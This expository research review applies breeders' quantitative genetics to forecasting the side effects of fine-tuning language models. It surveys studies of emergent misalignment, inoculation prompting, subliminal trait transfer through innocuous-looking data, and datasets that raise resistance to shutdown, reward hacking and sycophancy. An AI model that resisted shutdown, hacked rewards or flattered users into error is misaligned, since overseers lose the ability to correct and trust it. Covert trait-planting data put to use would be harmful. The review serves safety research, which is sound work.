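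A more direct method is to block the suspected shared cause during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) did this with concept ablation, which removes chosen directions from a model's activations while it trains. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalized an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whenever training strengthened selected misalignment features beyond their original level. Averaged over six training subjects, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93 percent. The models gave the bad advice they had trained on only about 4 percent less often, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

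The narrow behavior disappeared along with the broad one in Nadaf's experiment but not in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's, which suggests that the two behaviors share some internal causes but not all. The studies used different models and different kinds of blocking, so other explanations are possible. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, misalignment also came back when training continued for longer, apparently through other features or layers, which would limit the usefulness of blocking a single pleiotropic cause.

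It may also be possible to change how behaviors are linked. One researcher fine-tuned a model to write in capital letters using a LoRA adapter, then froze the adapter and trained the model's underlying parameters. The model learned to express a love of owls when the adapter was attached and to answer normally when it was detached. After the researcher discarded the adapter, the model behaved normally until new training taught it to write in capitals. That training also brought back the love of owls.

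The same researcher used a similar method to weaken emergent misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each of five rounds, a new adapter trained on bad medical advice stayed frozen while the parameters underneath learned to give the original model's answers to unrelated questions. New fine-tuning on bad advice then had smaller side effects, even in two subjects that the method had not used:

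| Subject of the bad advice | Misalignment outside the subject | Misalignment within the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Finance | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

In the training equation, this method changes J, and with it the counterpart of G, but leaves the fine-tuning data the same. Breeders have no comparable way to change the effects of a herd's genes. The results come from one small model, and the researcher did not test whether weakening this link had side effects.

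### Ordinary learning without a shared persona

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment needs no special shared cause. In this account, what a model learns from its training examples spreads to other prompts that it represents similarly. This is close to the idea behind the tangent kernel, though Li and colleagues compared activations instead of gradients.

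Researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After training, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with only −0.07 for the original models. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result. Distance did not predict smaller changes well, such as the effect of adding random tokens to a prompt.

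The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, without changing the substance. The code versions produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average. This supports the critic who argued that the advice datasets had a strong effect because they resembled the test questions.

Li and colleagues also found limits to the shared misalignment direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from different models. Li and colleagues found a similar figure, 0.77, between the directions for medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3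 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3 percent.

Their last argument is that fine-tuned models do not behave like models told to be evil. The fine-tuned models were most harmful close to the training data, while the harmfulness of models told to be evil had no consistent relationship to distance from that data. This rules out a complete switch to an evil persona. It is weaker evidence against Marks and colleagues' account, in which training only makes some characters more likely, perhaps more so in some conversations than in others.

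The two accounts mostly explain different things. Distance helps predict which prompts will draw harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a model fine-tuned only on bad code would talk about enslaving humans. A link between traits in human text could explain that. Distance also doesn't easily explain why the misalignment largely disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching, since those requests were still about programming.

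That experiment is the best evidence for personas, but it may not hold for every model. Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would change a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. This change is ηJCg for the sign-based step that Adam takes at the start. The step raised the preference more for insecure code than for the same code in a teaching context, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect they shared. An ordinary chat dataset raised it more than either. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, whereas the persona account predicts a higher rate for insecure code.

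The effects of superficial properties of the data can also look like a change of persona. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to almost normal behavior with 120 examples of secure code, as if they had switched the original persona back on. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in other models, but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that differences in training setups have prevented researchers from testing the competing explanations against each other.

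Most plausibly, models have several shared internal causes of misbehavior, and the training data's subject and format determine which ones fine-tuning strengthens. If so, a forecaster could not measure one link between "bad training data" and "misalignment" and apply it everywhere. It would be safer to treat harmful advice and harmful code as separate traits, as Falconer did with growth on two diets, and measure how strongly each is linked to the behaviors of interest.

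## What a training dataset selects for

To forecast side effects, a developer needs to know both the links between behaviors and β, the selection gradients, but β is unknown for a new dataset. Developers usually choose a dataset for its task, but its answers may differ from the model's usual answers in many other ways.

### The omitted-trait problem

Breeders can use the formula β = P⁻¹S to separate the traits they selected from those that changed through correlation with them, but only if they have measured every trait that affected selection. If they leave one out, the formula assigns its effect to the measured traits correlated with it. Any other changes caused by selection on the missing trait then look like correlated responses to selection on the measured ones.

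Supervised fine-tuning has something close to a selection differential, which is the gap between the training answers and the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. If a model trained on a large sample of its own answers, the updates would cancel on average, so the systematic part of training comes from this gap.

In a simplified model, this gap leads to the breeders' formula. Suppose an answer's log-probability depends on a weighted sum of a few traits, and training adjusts the weights. The slope of the training objective with respect to each weight is then the gap in that trait. Call these gaps S, and let P be the covariance matrix of the traits among the model's own answers. A small change in the weights moves the average traits by P times that change, so the slope with respect to the traits themselves is β = P⁻¹S. Real models are far more complicated, and no published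 study appears to estimate β this way, but the formula shows that doing so would require measuring S and P.

In an invented example, a developer wants a warmer customer-service model and buys a set of friendly answers. The answers are 0.5 standard deviations warmer than the model's own and 1 standard deviation more flattering, but the developer doesn't measure flattery. Among the model's own answers, warmth and flattery have a correlation of 0.5.

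| | Warmth | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the training answers and the model's own (S) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gradient if the developer measures both traits (β) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient if the developer measures only warmth | 0.5 | – |

All of the selection pressure is on flattery. The training answers are warmer only by as much as flattering answers usually are. Suppose that the step size is 1 and that, in the counterpart of G, accuracy has a covariance of 0.2 with warmth and −0.5 with flattery. The developer forecasts that accuracy will rise by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but it falls by 0.5.

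If warmth and flattery have a covariance of 0.3, warmth rises by 0.3 while accuracy falls, and the developer may wrongly conclude that warmth caused the errors. Suppose the developer then buys new answers that are just as flattering as the old ones but no warmer than the model's own. The gradients become −0.67 on warmth and 1.33 on flattery, and accuracy still falls, by 0.8.

Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiment could have a milder version of this problem, because a warm rewrite may also be more reassuring or agreeable. Their cold control can't show which part of the warm style raises errors.

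### Patterns that nobody asked for

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built datasets with a known extra trait. In one, the user always proposes a correct solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem, and the model praises the user, agrees and works through the problem. A habit of agreeing with the user would fit these examples just as well as a habit of checking the solution, and a small Gemma model trained on them also agreed with users who were wrong.

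Researchers used another dataset to train a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Reviews that mentioned ambiance all had a score of 3 or 4, and the others all had a score of 2 or lower. The intended trait is good judgment of reviews, but a rule about the word "ambiance" would also do well on these examples. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test reviews, the model's accuracy fell.

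Apparent intent is harder to identify. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of an assistant expressing unusual tastes in art, music and literature. Asked what music it likes, the assistant might choose out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers are harmless, but training on them caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. The researchers suggest that the model still picks up some ill intent from the odd answers. If they are right, a list of the dataset's topics and opinions would omit the trait that matters.

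### Inoculation prompting

Both teams changed what a model learned from a dataset without changing the dataset's answers. They added instructions to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted trait, fine-tuned as usual, and left the instructions out when testing. They call this inoculation prompting.

In Tan and colleagues' simplest dataset, the answers to math questions are in Spanish and all capital letters. A model trained on it also answers questions on other subjects in capitalized Spanish. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When they added an instruction to capitalize instead, it learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The Spanish instruction also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, but this did not happen with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen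 model.

The difference between the training answers and those the model would have given anyway explains this result fairly well. A model told to speak Spanish would already have answered in Spanish, so it has little to learn about Spanish from the examples. It would not have used capitals, so it still has to learn those. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Breeders do something comparable when they correct a cow's milk record for unusually good feed, so that they don't attribute the effect of her diet to her genes.

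A more practical test added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of reward hacking and the unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset and showed it without the instruction. So the pressures toward insecure code and general malice are at least partly separable, even though both come from the same answers.

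Whether the instruction works depends on its meaning. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention them failed. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. An inoculation that relied on such an association worked after this training but not before.

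If the gap explanation is right, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly before training should also inoculate against it better. Wichers and colleagues compared the two across all the instructions they tried, including some unrelated ones:

| Unwanted behavior | Correlation between bringing out the behavior and preventing it |
|---|---|
| Scoring reviews by whether they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
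| Toxic replies on Reddit | 0.69 |
| Sycophancy about math | 0.57 |
| Reward hacking (Mixtral) | 0.57 |

A fifth case does not fit, because none of the instructions made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat on programming tests before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned. An instruction may make a cheating answer more likely but still too rare to appear in a sample, and counting behaviors would then miss part of the gap. Small changes in wording also had large effects. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

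The sycophancy experiment also separated praise from agreement with wrong answers, two traits that a judge might have scored as one. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement. To reduce agreement, the researchers had to tell the model that the user was right or to act as if the user were.

Inoculation does not always remove the trait. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt they had not used in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Models trained on insecure code requested for teaching behaved similarly, which suggests that a harmless reason in the request acts as an inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under several system prompts, including a benign one.

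The training may therefore have selected for a conditional trait, such as malice under certain instructions. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would conclude that the training had succeeded. Breeders face the same problem when they select animals on one diet and sell them to farmers who feed them another.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can pass on a trait that a person could not detect by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned student models on number sequences, code or written reasoning from a teacher model that had a particular trait. The data did not mention the trait. According to the summary in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, the students still acquired preferences for particular animals and trees, and in some cases misalignment.

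A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount, d. Let K be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on the training prompts change with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Kd. In the simplest case, where training minimizes the squared difference, one step moves the student by

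Δθ = ηKᵀKd

The overlap between this step and d is η times the squared length of Kd, which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student toward the teacher overall, or at least not away from it. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind. The result does not guarantee that every behavior will move toward the teacher's, because the behavior scores change by ηJKᵀKd, while copying the teacher completely would change them by Jd.

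The argument depends on a shared starting point, so it can't explain every hidden transfer. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) propose a more general account based on log-linearity. An instruction such as "you love owls" makes some answers slightly more likely and others slightly less. In their account, the change in an answer's log-probability is roughly a product of numbers describing the instruction and numbers describing the answer. If a dataset contains mostly answers that the instruction makes more likely, training on it has an effect similar to giving the instruction.

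Each answer can contribute very little. Suppose the instruction makes an ordinary answer about pasta 1 percent more likely, which adds about 0.01 to its log-probability. Nobody would notice the connection between that one answer and the instruction, but over 5,000 answers with the same increase, the total is about 50. In an ordinary dataset, the increases and decreases would mostly cancel. A developer could calculate the average change before training to estimate the pressure toward whatever the instruction describes.

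It is less clear how well this works outside preference data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* applied a version of the method to supervised fine-tuning for eight behaviors, and only four of the resulting datasets passed its tests. This was a hard test of the method, because Aden-Ali and colleagues designed it mainly for pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Estimating the pressure from activations

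*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gap directly. It takes the model's average activations on the training answers, subtracts its average activations on its own answers to the same prompts, and measures how far the difference points along the persona vector for a trait such as sycophancy. A large positive projection suggests that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait.

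In breeders' terms, this projection estimates S rather than β. If the vectors for warmth and flattery overlap, data that select only for flattery will project positively onto warmth too. A researcher could try to separate the two traits using the covariances among the model's own answers, as in the customer-service example, but only for traits that already have a vector.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, make forecasts without choosing a trait vector. They run the original model on the training examples, average its activations at the last token of each, and add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. Any shift in the answers is the forecast. Forecasting took 449 seconds for one dataset, compared with 2,519 seconds for the fine-tuning itself.

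Their main test used data with hidden preferences, from which people and language models had removed every visible reference to the target. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target as its favorite:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
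| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Three of the four forecasts are in the right direction, but the one for Reagan captures only about a seventh of the change. On a larger Qwen model, the panda forecast was 23.2 percent and the outcome was 63.4 percent. Neither a search for suspicious keywords nor GPT-4o acting as a judge found anything in the data, so even these rough forecasts are an improvement. But the researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. Someone forecasting a real training run would need a rule for choosing the strength in advance.

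The method may have estimated the direction of the data's pressure on the New York preference correctly but missed a much larger, unrelated change, which would explain why its forecast looks like a complete failure. In a control, fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York to 0.8 percent, so most of the fall was generic drift. Compared with that control, the data with the hidden preference pushed the model slightly toward New York.

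The averages also include whatever the training examples share with ordinary text, because Wang and colleagues do not subtract the model's activations on its own answers. This resembles estimating selection from the parents' average milk yield without knowing the herd's average. The missing baseline may be one reason the forecasts distinguish poorly between datasets in a second test, on unsafe answers. The original model's rate of unsafe answers was 40.75 percent. The forecast was about 45 percent for both secure and insecure code, and the rates after training were 47.85 percent for secure code and 45.4 percent for insecure code. For harmless instructions with no safety content, the forecast was 52.1 percent and the actual rate was 44.85 percent.

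### Forecasts by a model that reads the data

A language model can also read the examples and judge what they encourage. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and excessive refusal. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase a particular failure. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model.

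The test used only the five most capable models and only datasets that the forecaster had not seen. This left 426 questions, and the failure increased in 95 of them. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case with an increase than to a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Frontier models that simply answered the questions scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers' own system reached 0.80. It starts with GPT-5, which samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores how coherently the data push toward each failure. A simple statistical model combines four numbers:

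| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Highest coherence score for any failure | +2.40 |
| How often this failure increased in earlier training runs | +0.96 |
| Coherence score for this failure | −0.50 |
| How often the model showed this failure before training | −0.19 |

The coherence score for a failure is the closest analogue here to a selection gradient. How often the failure increased in earlier runs indicates how easily training changes it, so this frequency resembles a diagonal entry of G. There are no separate entries for links between particular failures. The highest coherence score stands in for all of them, on the assumption that data which push hard toward one kind of misbehavior will encourage the others too.

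That assumption worked well. The highest score had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that increased after training. The two scores are almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.97, so the negative weight on the specific score does not mean that encouraging deception prevents it. If both scores rise by one standard deviation, the estimated odds of an increase rise about sevenfold. So the reader could detect general pressure toward misbehavior, but had trouble telling which misbehavior the data favored. This fits the evidence for shared internal causes, although the reader may also have given similar scores to everything in a bad dataset.

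The forecasts are useful as probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.134. Always forecasting 22 percent, the overall rate of increases, would have scored 0.173. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206.

Reading the data isn't enough to predict every side effect, because the same dataset affects models differently. Chen and colleagues divided up the variation in outcomes across the training questions. The kind of failure accounted for 8 percent, the dataset for 33 percent and the model for 19 percent. The other 40 percent came from particular combinations of model and dataset, or from measurement noise. Lande's equation implies that effects will depend on the combination, because the same β has different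 effects when G differs.

The test covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It measures failures with multiple-choice questions and counts only increases in failures, so it does not test forecasts of how large an increase will be or of any improvement. The researchers also used the readings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

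### A collection of surprising datasets

Until recently, researchers could test such methods on only dozens of datasets known to have surprising side effects. The DSSE-1 collection, from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, contains 6,575, covering eight behaviors that include resisting shutdown, acting distressed, encouraging drunk driving and taking on a 19th-century persona. The datasets came from an automated search for sets of about 150 examples that changed a small Qwen model's behavior, read like ordinary training data and had effects that language models were unlikely to predict. Separate models then checked the results.

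After training on one dataset of everyday questions and ordinary answers, the model apologizes repeatedly when criticized. Many of the side effects are small, and some don't recur reliably. When the researchers retrained on 540 datasets from an expanded version of the collection, only 66 percent again passed the test for the intended behavior.

The researchers also fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on every dataset. For 72 percent of the datasets, the behavior increased in all five. The figure was 53 percent for datasets whose effect no language model had predicted and 84 percent for the easiest to predict. This suggests that much of the pressure comes from the data and not from peculiarities of the first model. These figures probably include some generic drift, because a behavior counted as transferred if it exceeded the model's rate before fine-tuning, and the researchers later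 found that ordinary training data could also raise some behaviors above that rate.

The machine-learning researchers mentioned earlier were right in 63 percent of their 168 predictions about 64 of these datasets. Each of the 21 participants first saw ten examples from a dataset, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 percent of trials on the same datasets. Random guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, because most of the datasets increased several behaviors and any of them counted as a correct answer.

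This way of scoring rewards a forecaster for having a good default answer. Of the 64 datasets, 43 increased resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer without reading the data would have been right 67 percent of the time, more often than the human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted resistance to shutdown in 64 of the 82 trials in which it did not name the intended behavior. If only the intended behavior counts as correct, the model was right in 57 percent of trials and the human researchers in 21 percent, with chance at 12.5 percent. The model still did better, but its raw score of 86 percent overstates how much it inferred from the data.

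The same problem inflates the measure of surprise. The researchers called a dataset surprising when language models failed to name its intended behavior, even if the models named another behavior that the dataset also increased. All three models missed the intended behavior for 44 percent of the 540 sampled datasets. That share fell to 28 percent when the researchers accepted any behavior that had increased as a correct answer.

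Lande's equation leads us to expect several side effects at once. In the same sample, which covered 18 behaviors, 96 percent of the datasets increased at least one behavior besides the intended one, and the average was four. Three behaviors each increased after training on more than half of the datasets: resisting shutdown, endorsing users' delusions and calling for faster AI development. Strong links between behaviors could produce this pattern, as could an unmeasured trait that all of the datasets select for. The researchers suspect that such a trait explains the increased resistance to shutdown. Fine-tuning seems to make the small model engage with questions that it used to answer with disclaimers or stock refusals, which gives it more opportunity to object to being shut down.

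### Reading the data and scoring a list of traits

A reader can suggest behaviors that a fixed list leaves out because nobody thought to measure them. In the customer-service example, someone who read twenty of the friendly answers would probably notice the flattery. There is modest evidence that such open-ended suggestions can be right. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four guesses about each of the 540 datasets in the sample without seeing a list of options. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports that 19 percent of the time a guess matched a behavior that had increased, and 7 percent of the time it matched one that had not.

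A fixed list is better for measuring direction and size. With a list like Hunter and colleagues', researchers can record decreases, small shifts and traits that did not change, and compare them on one scale. Estimating G also requires these measurements, because researchers can't calculate the covariance of a trait that appears in one reader's report but not in the next. Listed traits can even reveal pressure that no reader could see, if the preference hidden in a set of numbers shows up in the model's activations.

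The two approaches can therefore supply different parts of β. A reader proposes traits, and activations or sampled answers show how far the training data differ from the model's own answers on each trait. Inoculation could then test the result. If the developer suspects flattery, repeating the training with an instruction to flatter should prevent most of the loss of accuracy, while an instruction to be warm should prevent less.

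## Estimating which behaviors move together

Lande's equation has two terms, and estimating what a dataset selects for gives us only one of them. The other is the counterpart of G, which nobody can read directly from a model's parameters. Breeders can't read G directly from a herd either, but they have several ways to estimate it and know a good deal about how those estimates go wrong.

### Relatives, pedigrees and selection lines

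Breeders infer G from how closely relatives resemble each other. *Are we underestimating the genetic variances of dimorphic traits?* gives two standard rules for estimating additive variance. It is twice the covariance between parents' and offspring's trait values, or four times the variance among families whose members share a father. Similar rules give genetic covariances. For example, twice the covariance between milk yield in mothers and fertility in their daughters estimates the genetic covariance of the two traits, if mothers and daughters don't share an environment.

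The second rule suits cattle, because one bull can have hundreds of calves in different herds. Suppose 100 bulls have 20 daughters each, and a trait has a variance of 1 and a heritability of 0.3. A bull passes on half his breeding value, so the true family averages have a variance of 0.3 / 4 = 0.075. The observed averages have a larger variance, about 0.121, because differences within a family don't average out completely over 20 daughters. Fan and Johnstone (2016), in *Eigenvalue Distributions of Variance Components Estimators in High-Dimensional Random Effects Models*, give an estimator for this half-sibling design. It uses the variation within families to calculate the excess, here 0.046, and subtracts it. Multiplying the remaining 0.075 by four gives the genetic variance, 0.3. This estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. With only ten bulls, the standard error would be about 0.23,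 nearly as large as the genetic variance.

The rule also fails if the individuals aren't related as assumed. *Breeding without Breeding* reports a heritability of 0.33 for tree height when researchers treated each mother's seedlings as half-siblings. The estimate fell to 0.14 after they identified the fathers of about a quarter of the trees. Some of the trees were full siblings, so they resembled each other more than half-siblings would.

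The "animal model" uses every known relationship at once. In the notation of Runcie and Mukherjee (2012), in *Bayesian Sparse Factor Analysis of Genetic Covariance Matrices*, it is

y = Xb + Zu + e

where y contains the records for one trait, Xb the effects of known influences such as age and sex, u the breeding values and e everything else. Z matches breeding values to records. The model assumes that two animals' breeding values covary in proportion to their relatedness. With several traits, it estimates G as well as the breeding values.

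Including more relatives doesn't always improve the estimates much. Åkesson, Bensch and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Heritabilities and Genetic Correlations*, compared the animal model with parent-offspring regression on eight traits of great reed warblers. Adding more of the pedigree had little effect on the heritabilities or their standard errors, but using repeated measurements of the same birds generally made the estimates more precise. The animal model also often needs data on thousands of individuals, according to *A potential role for restricted intertactical heritability in preventing intralocus conflict*, which returned to parent-offspring regression after its own animal model failed to converge.

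Selection experiments can estimate the genetic correlation without a pedigree. By the two-trait formula, selecting on X moves Y by r_A σ_AY / σ_AX for each unit that X moves, and selecting on Y moves X by r_A σ_AX / σ_AY for each unit that Y moves. The product of these two ratios is r_A². In the earlier example, selection on X moved X by 0.56 and Y by 0.24, and selection on Y would move Y by 0.42 and X by 0.24. The product is (0.24 / 0.56) × (0.24 / 0.42) ≈ 0.25, so the realized genetic correlation is about 0.5. This method measures the correlated response directly, but it needs two selected lines to estimate one correlation, and drift can distort the response in either line.

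### Errors in large matrices

A G matrix for p traits contains p(p + 1) / 2 different numbers, which is 45 for nine traits and 2,278 for 67. *Tolerance measured at one developmental stage mispredicts climate resilience in an animal* had 51 family averages for nine traits and reports that the full additive matrix could not be identified. By contrast, *Performance of penalized maximum likelihood in estimation of genetic covariances matrices* mentions an analysis of 25 traits, or 325 numbers, that drew on more than 100,000 sires.

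Estimates of large covariance matrices are also systematically wrong. A covariance matrix has independent axes, each a weighted combination of traits, and an eigenvalue is the variance along one axis. The largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too high and the smallest too low, although their average is right. With enough traits, some combination will vary a lot in the sample by chance.

Suppose a researcher measures 100 unrelated traits, each with a variance of 1, in 200 animals. Every true eigenvalue is 1, but under the Marchenko–Pastur law their estimates will spread from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the researcher would see strong links between unrelated traits. Fan and Johnstone extend this law to estimates of G, which can be even worse because the subtraction in the half-sibling method can produce a negative variance. In *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in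 Framingham*, some estimated genetic correlations fell below −1, which is impossible for a true correlation.

Researchers can reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that only a few axes matter. Runcie and Mukherjee call choosing how many to keep, known as the rank, a very difficult, unsolved problem. Meyer and Kirkpatrick (2008), in *Perils of Parsimony*, analyze the biases that come from ignoring some axes. According to *Principal component approach in variance component estimation for international sire evaluation*, too low a rank can also pick out the wrong axes. Runcie and Mukherjee's own method allows many hidden factors but assumes that most are unimportant and that each affects only a few traits. That may be reasonable for gene networks but would be riskier for language models, where a change of persona can alter dozens of behaviors.

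### Cheverud's conjecture

Cheverud's conjecture is that phenotypic correlations, which are much easier to measure, can be used in place of genetic ones. *Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations* (2018) tested this on 17 human traits in 108,035 people from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It split the people into two halves and found that genetic correlations in one half predicted phenotypic correlations in the other. *General dimensions of human brain morphometry inferred from genome‐wide association data* also found a close match between the two kinds of correlation across 3,403 pairs of brain regions (r = 0.84).

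The conjecture holds less well for other traits. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* notes that it rarely holds among life-history traits, such as development time and lifespan. In *Genomic Heritabilities and Correlations of 17 Traits Related to Obesity and Associated Conditions in the Japanese Population*, the phenotypic and genetic correlations between each of the three traits with low heritability and at least one other trait differed by more than 0.3.

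Heritability matters because it sets the weights in the formula for r_P. If two traits both have a heritability of 0.8, then r_P = 0.8 r_A + 0.2 r_E, so the phenotypic correlation mostly reflects genes. At a heritability of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the correlation mostly reflects the environment. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* likewise notes that most of the support for the conjecture comes from highly heritable traits.

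Breeders can also use the conjecture without relying on it completely. The supplement to *Simple penalties on maximum likelihood estimates of genetic parameters* tests a penalty that pulls estimated genetic correlations toward the phenotypic ones. Such a penalty has the most effect where the genetic data are weak.

### Four ways to estimate the links in a model

The easiest way to look for links between behaviors is to score many released models and correlate the results, which requires no training or access to parameters. These are phenotypic correlations, so they can appear even when training one behavior would not change the other. For example, a company may train its models to be both warm and cautious for unrelated reasons. More capable models may also score higher on many traits at once. And because models from one company often share data and methods, a sample of 50 models may include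 only a few independent families.

A second way is to fine-tune copies of one model toward different traits and score each copy on all of them. This takes one training run per trait. If the researcher knows what each run rewarded, the score changes from each run give one row of a response matrix, which shows how much training or steering each behavior changes every other. In the two-parameter model, rewarding warmth alone changes the scores by the first row of JJᵀ times the step size. Correlating the scores across copies ignores what each run rewarded and, as shown earlier, can make two traits look related even when training one doesn't change the other.

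Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, built a table like this for skills instead of behavioral traits. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each of nine datasets, then scored the original and the nine fine-tuned models on ten tasks. They analyzed the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a table varies most. Four components explained about 75 percent of the variance, and the researchers named them reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers.

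Those four components are weak evidence for four underlying abilities, because even in a ten-by-ten table of random numbers, the first four components would typically explain more than 80 percent of the variance. The names were also chosen after the analysis, and the "reasoning" component included sentiment in product reviews from Flipkart, an online shop.

The table is more useful for showing how much an entry depends on details of the dataset. Training on the Flipkart reviews raised accuracy on movie reviews from 51 to 77 percent. When the researchers increased the share of negative product reviews from about 20 to 50 percent, accuracy reached only 58 percent. Both datasets teach sentiment, so sentiment training has no single effect on movie-review accuracy. A researcher estimating G this way would need several datasets for each trait, much as a breeder needs several families.

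Steering each behavior directly, by adding a vector to the model's activations, avoids having to choose training data. But filling in the matrix takes a large number of answers, and adding a vector may not have the same effects as training.

The remaining approach is to infer the links before changing the model. Computing JCJᵀ requires only the gradient of each behavior score. A judge's score can't be differentiated directly, but a researcher can estimate its gradient by sampling answers and averaging the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by how far each answer's score is above or below average. Using the same answers for every behavior saves sampling, but it biases the estimate of G toward the phenotypic correlations, because chance errors in two behaviors' gradients will be correlated if the behaviors tend to appear in the same answers. Using separate answers for the two gradients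 would prevent this bias. The result would still apply only to small training steps and a known optimizer.

Activations are easier to work with than gradients, and Ong and colleagues tested forecasts from them against a large measured matrix.

### A measured matrix of 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their list of behaviors covers seven areas, including coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety, and contains behaviors such as empathy, humor, refusal strictness and asking for clarification. They made each steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and counted it as valid only if it changed the behavior it was made for in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They kept behaviors without a valid vector on the list as possible side effects.

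Some behaviors can appear only in certain conversations, so the researchers used 16 prompts from each of six settings, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. For each vector, they chose a range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent, then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths. This produced 1,920 answers for each behavior, or about 128,000 per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. At the paper's stated rates, generating and judging the answers took roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model.

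For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in the matrix. They multiplied this slope by the width of the strength range to get the total change in score, and corrected the significance tests to account for testing thousands of pairs.

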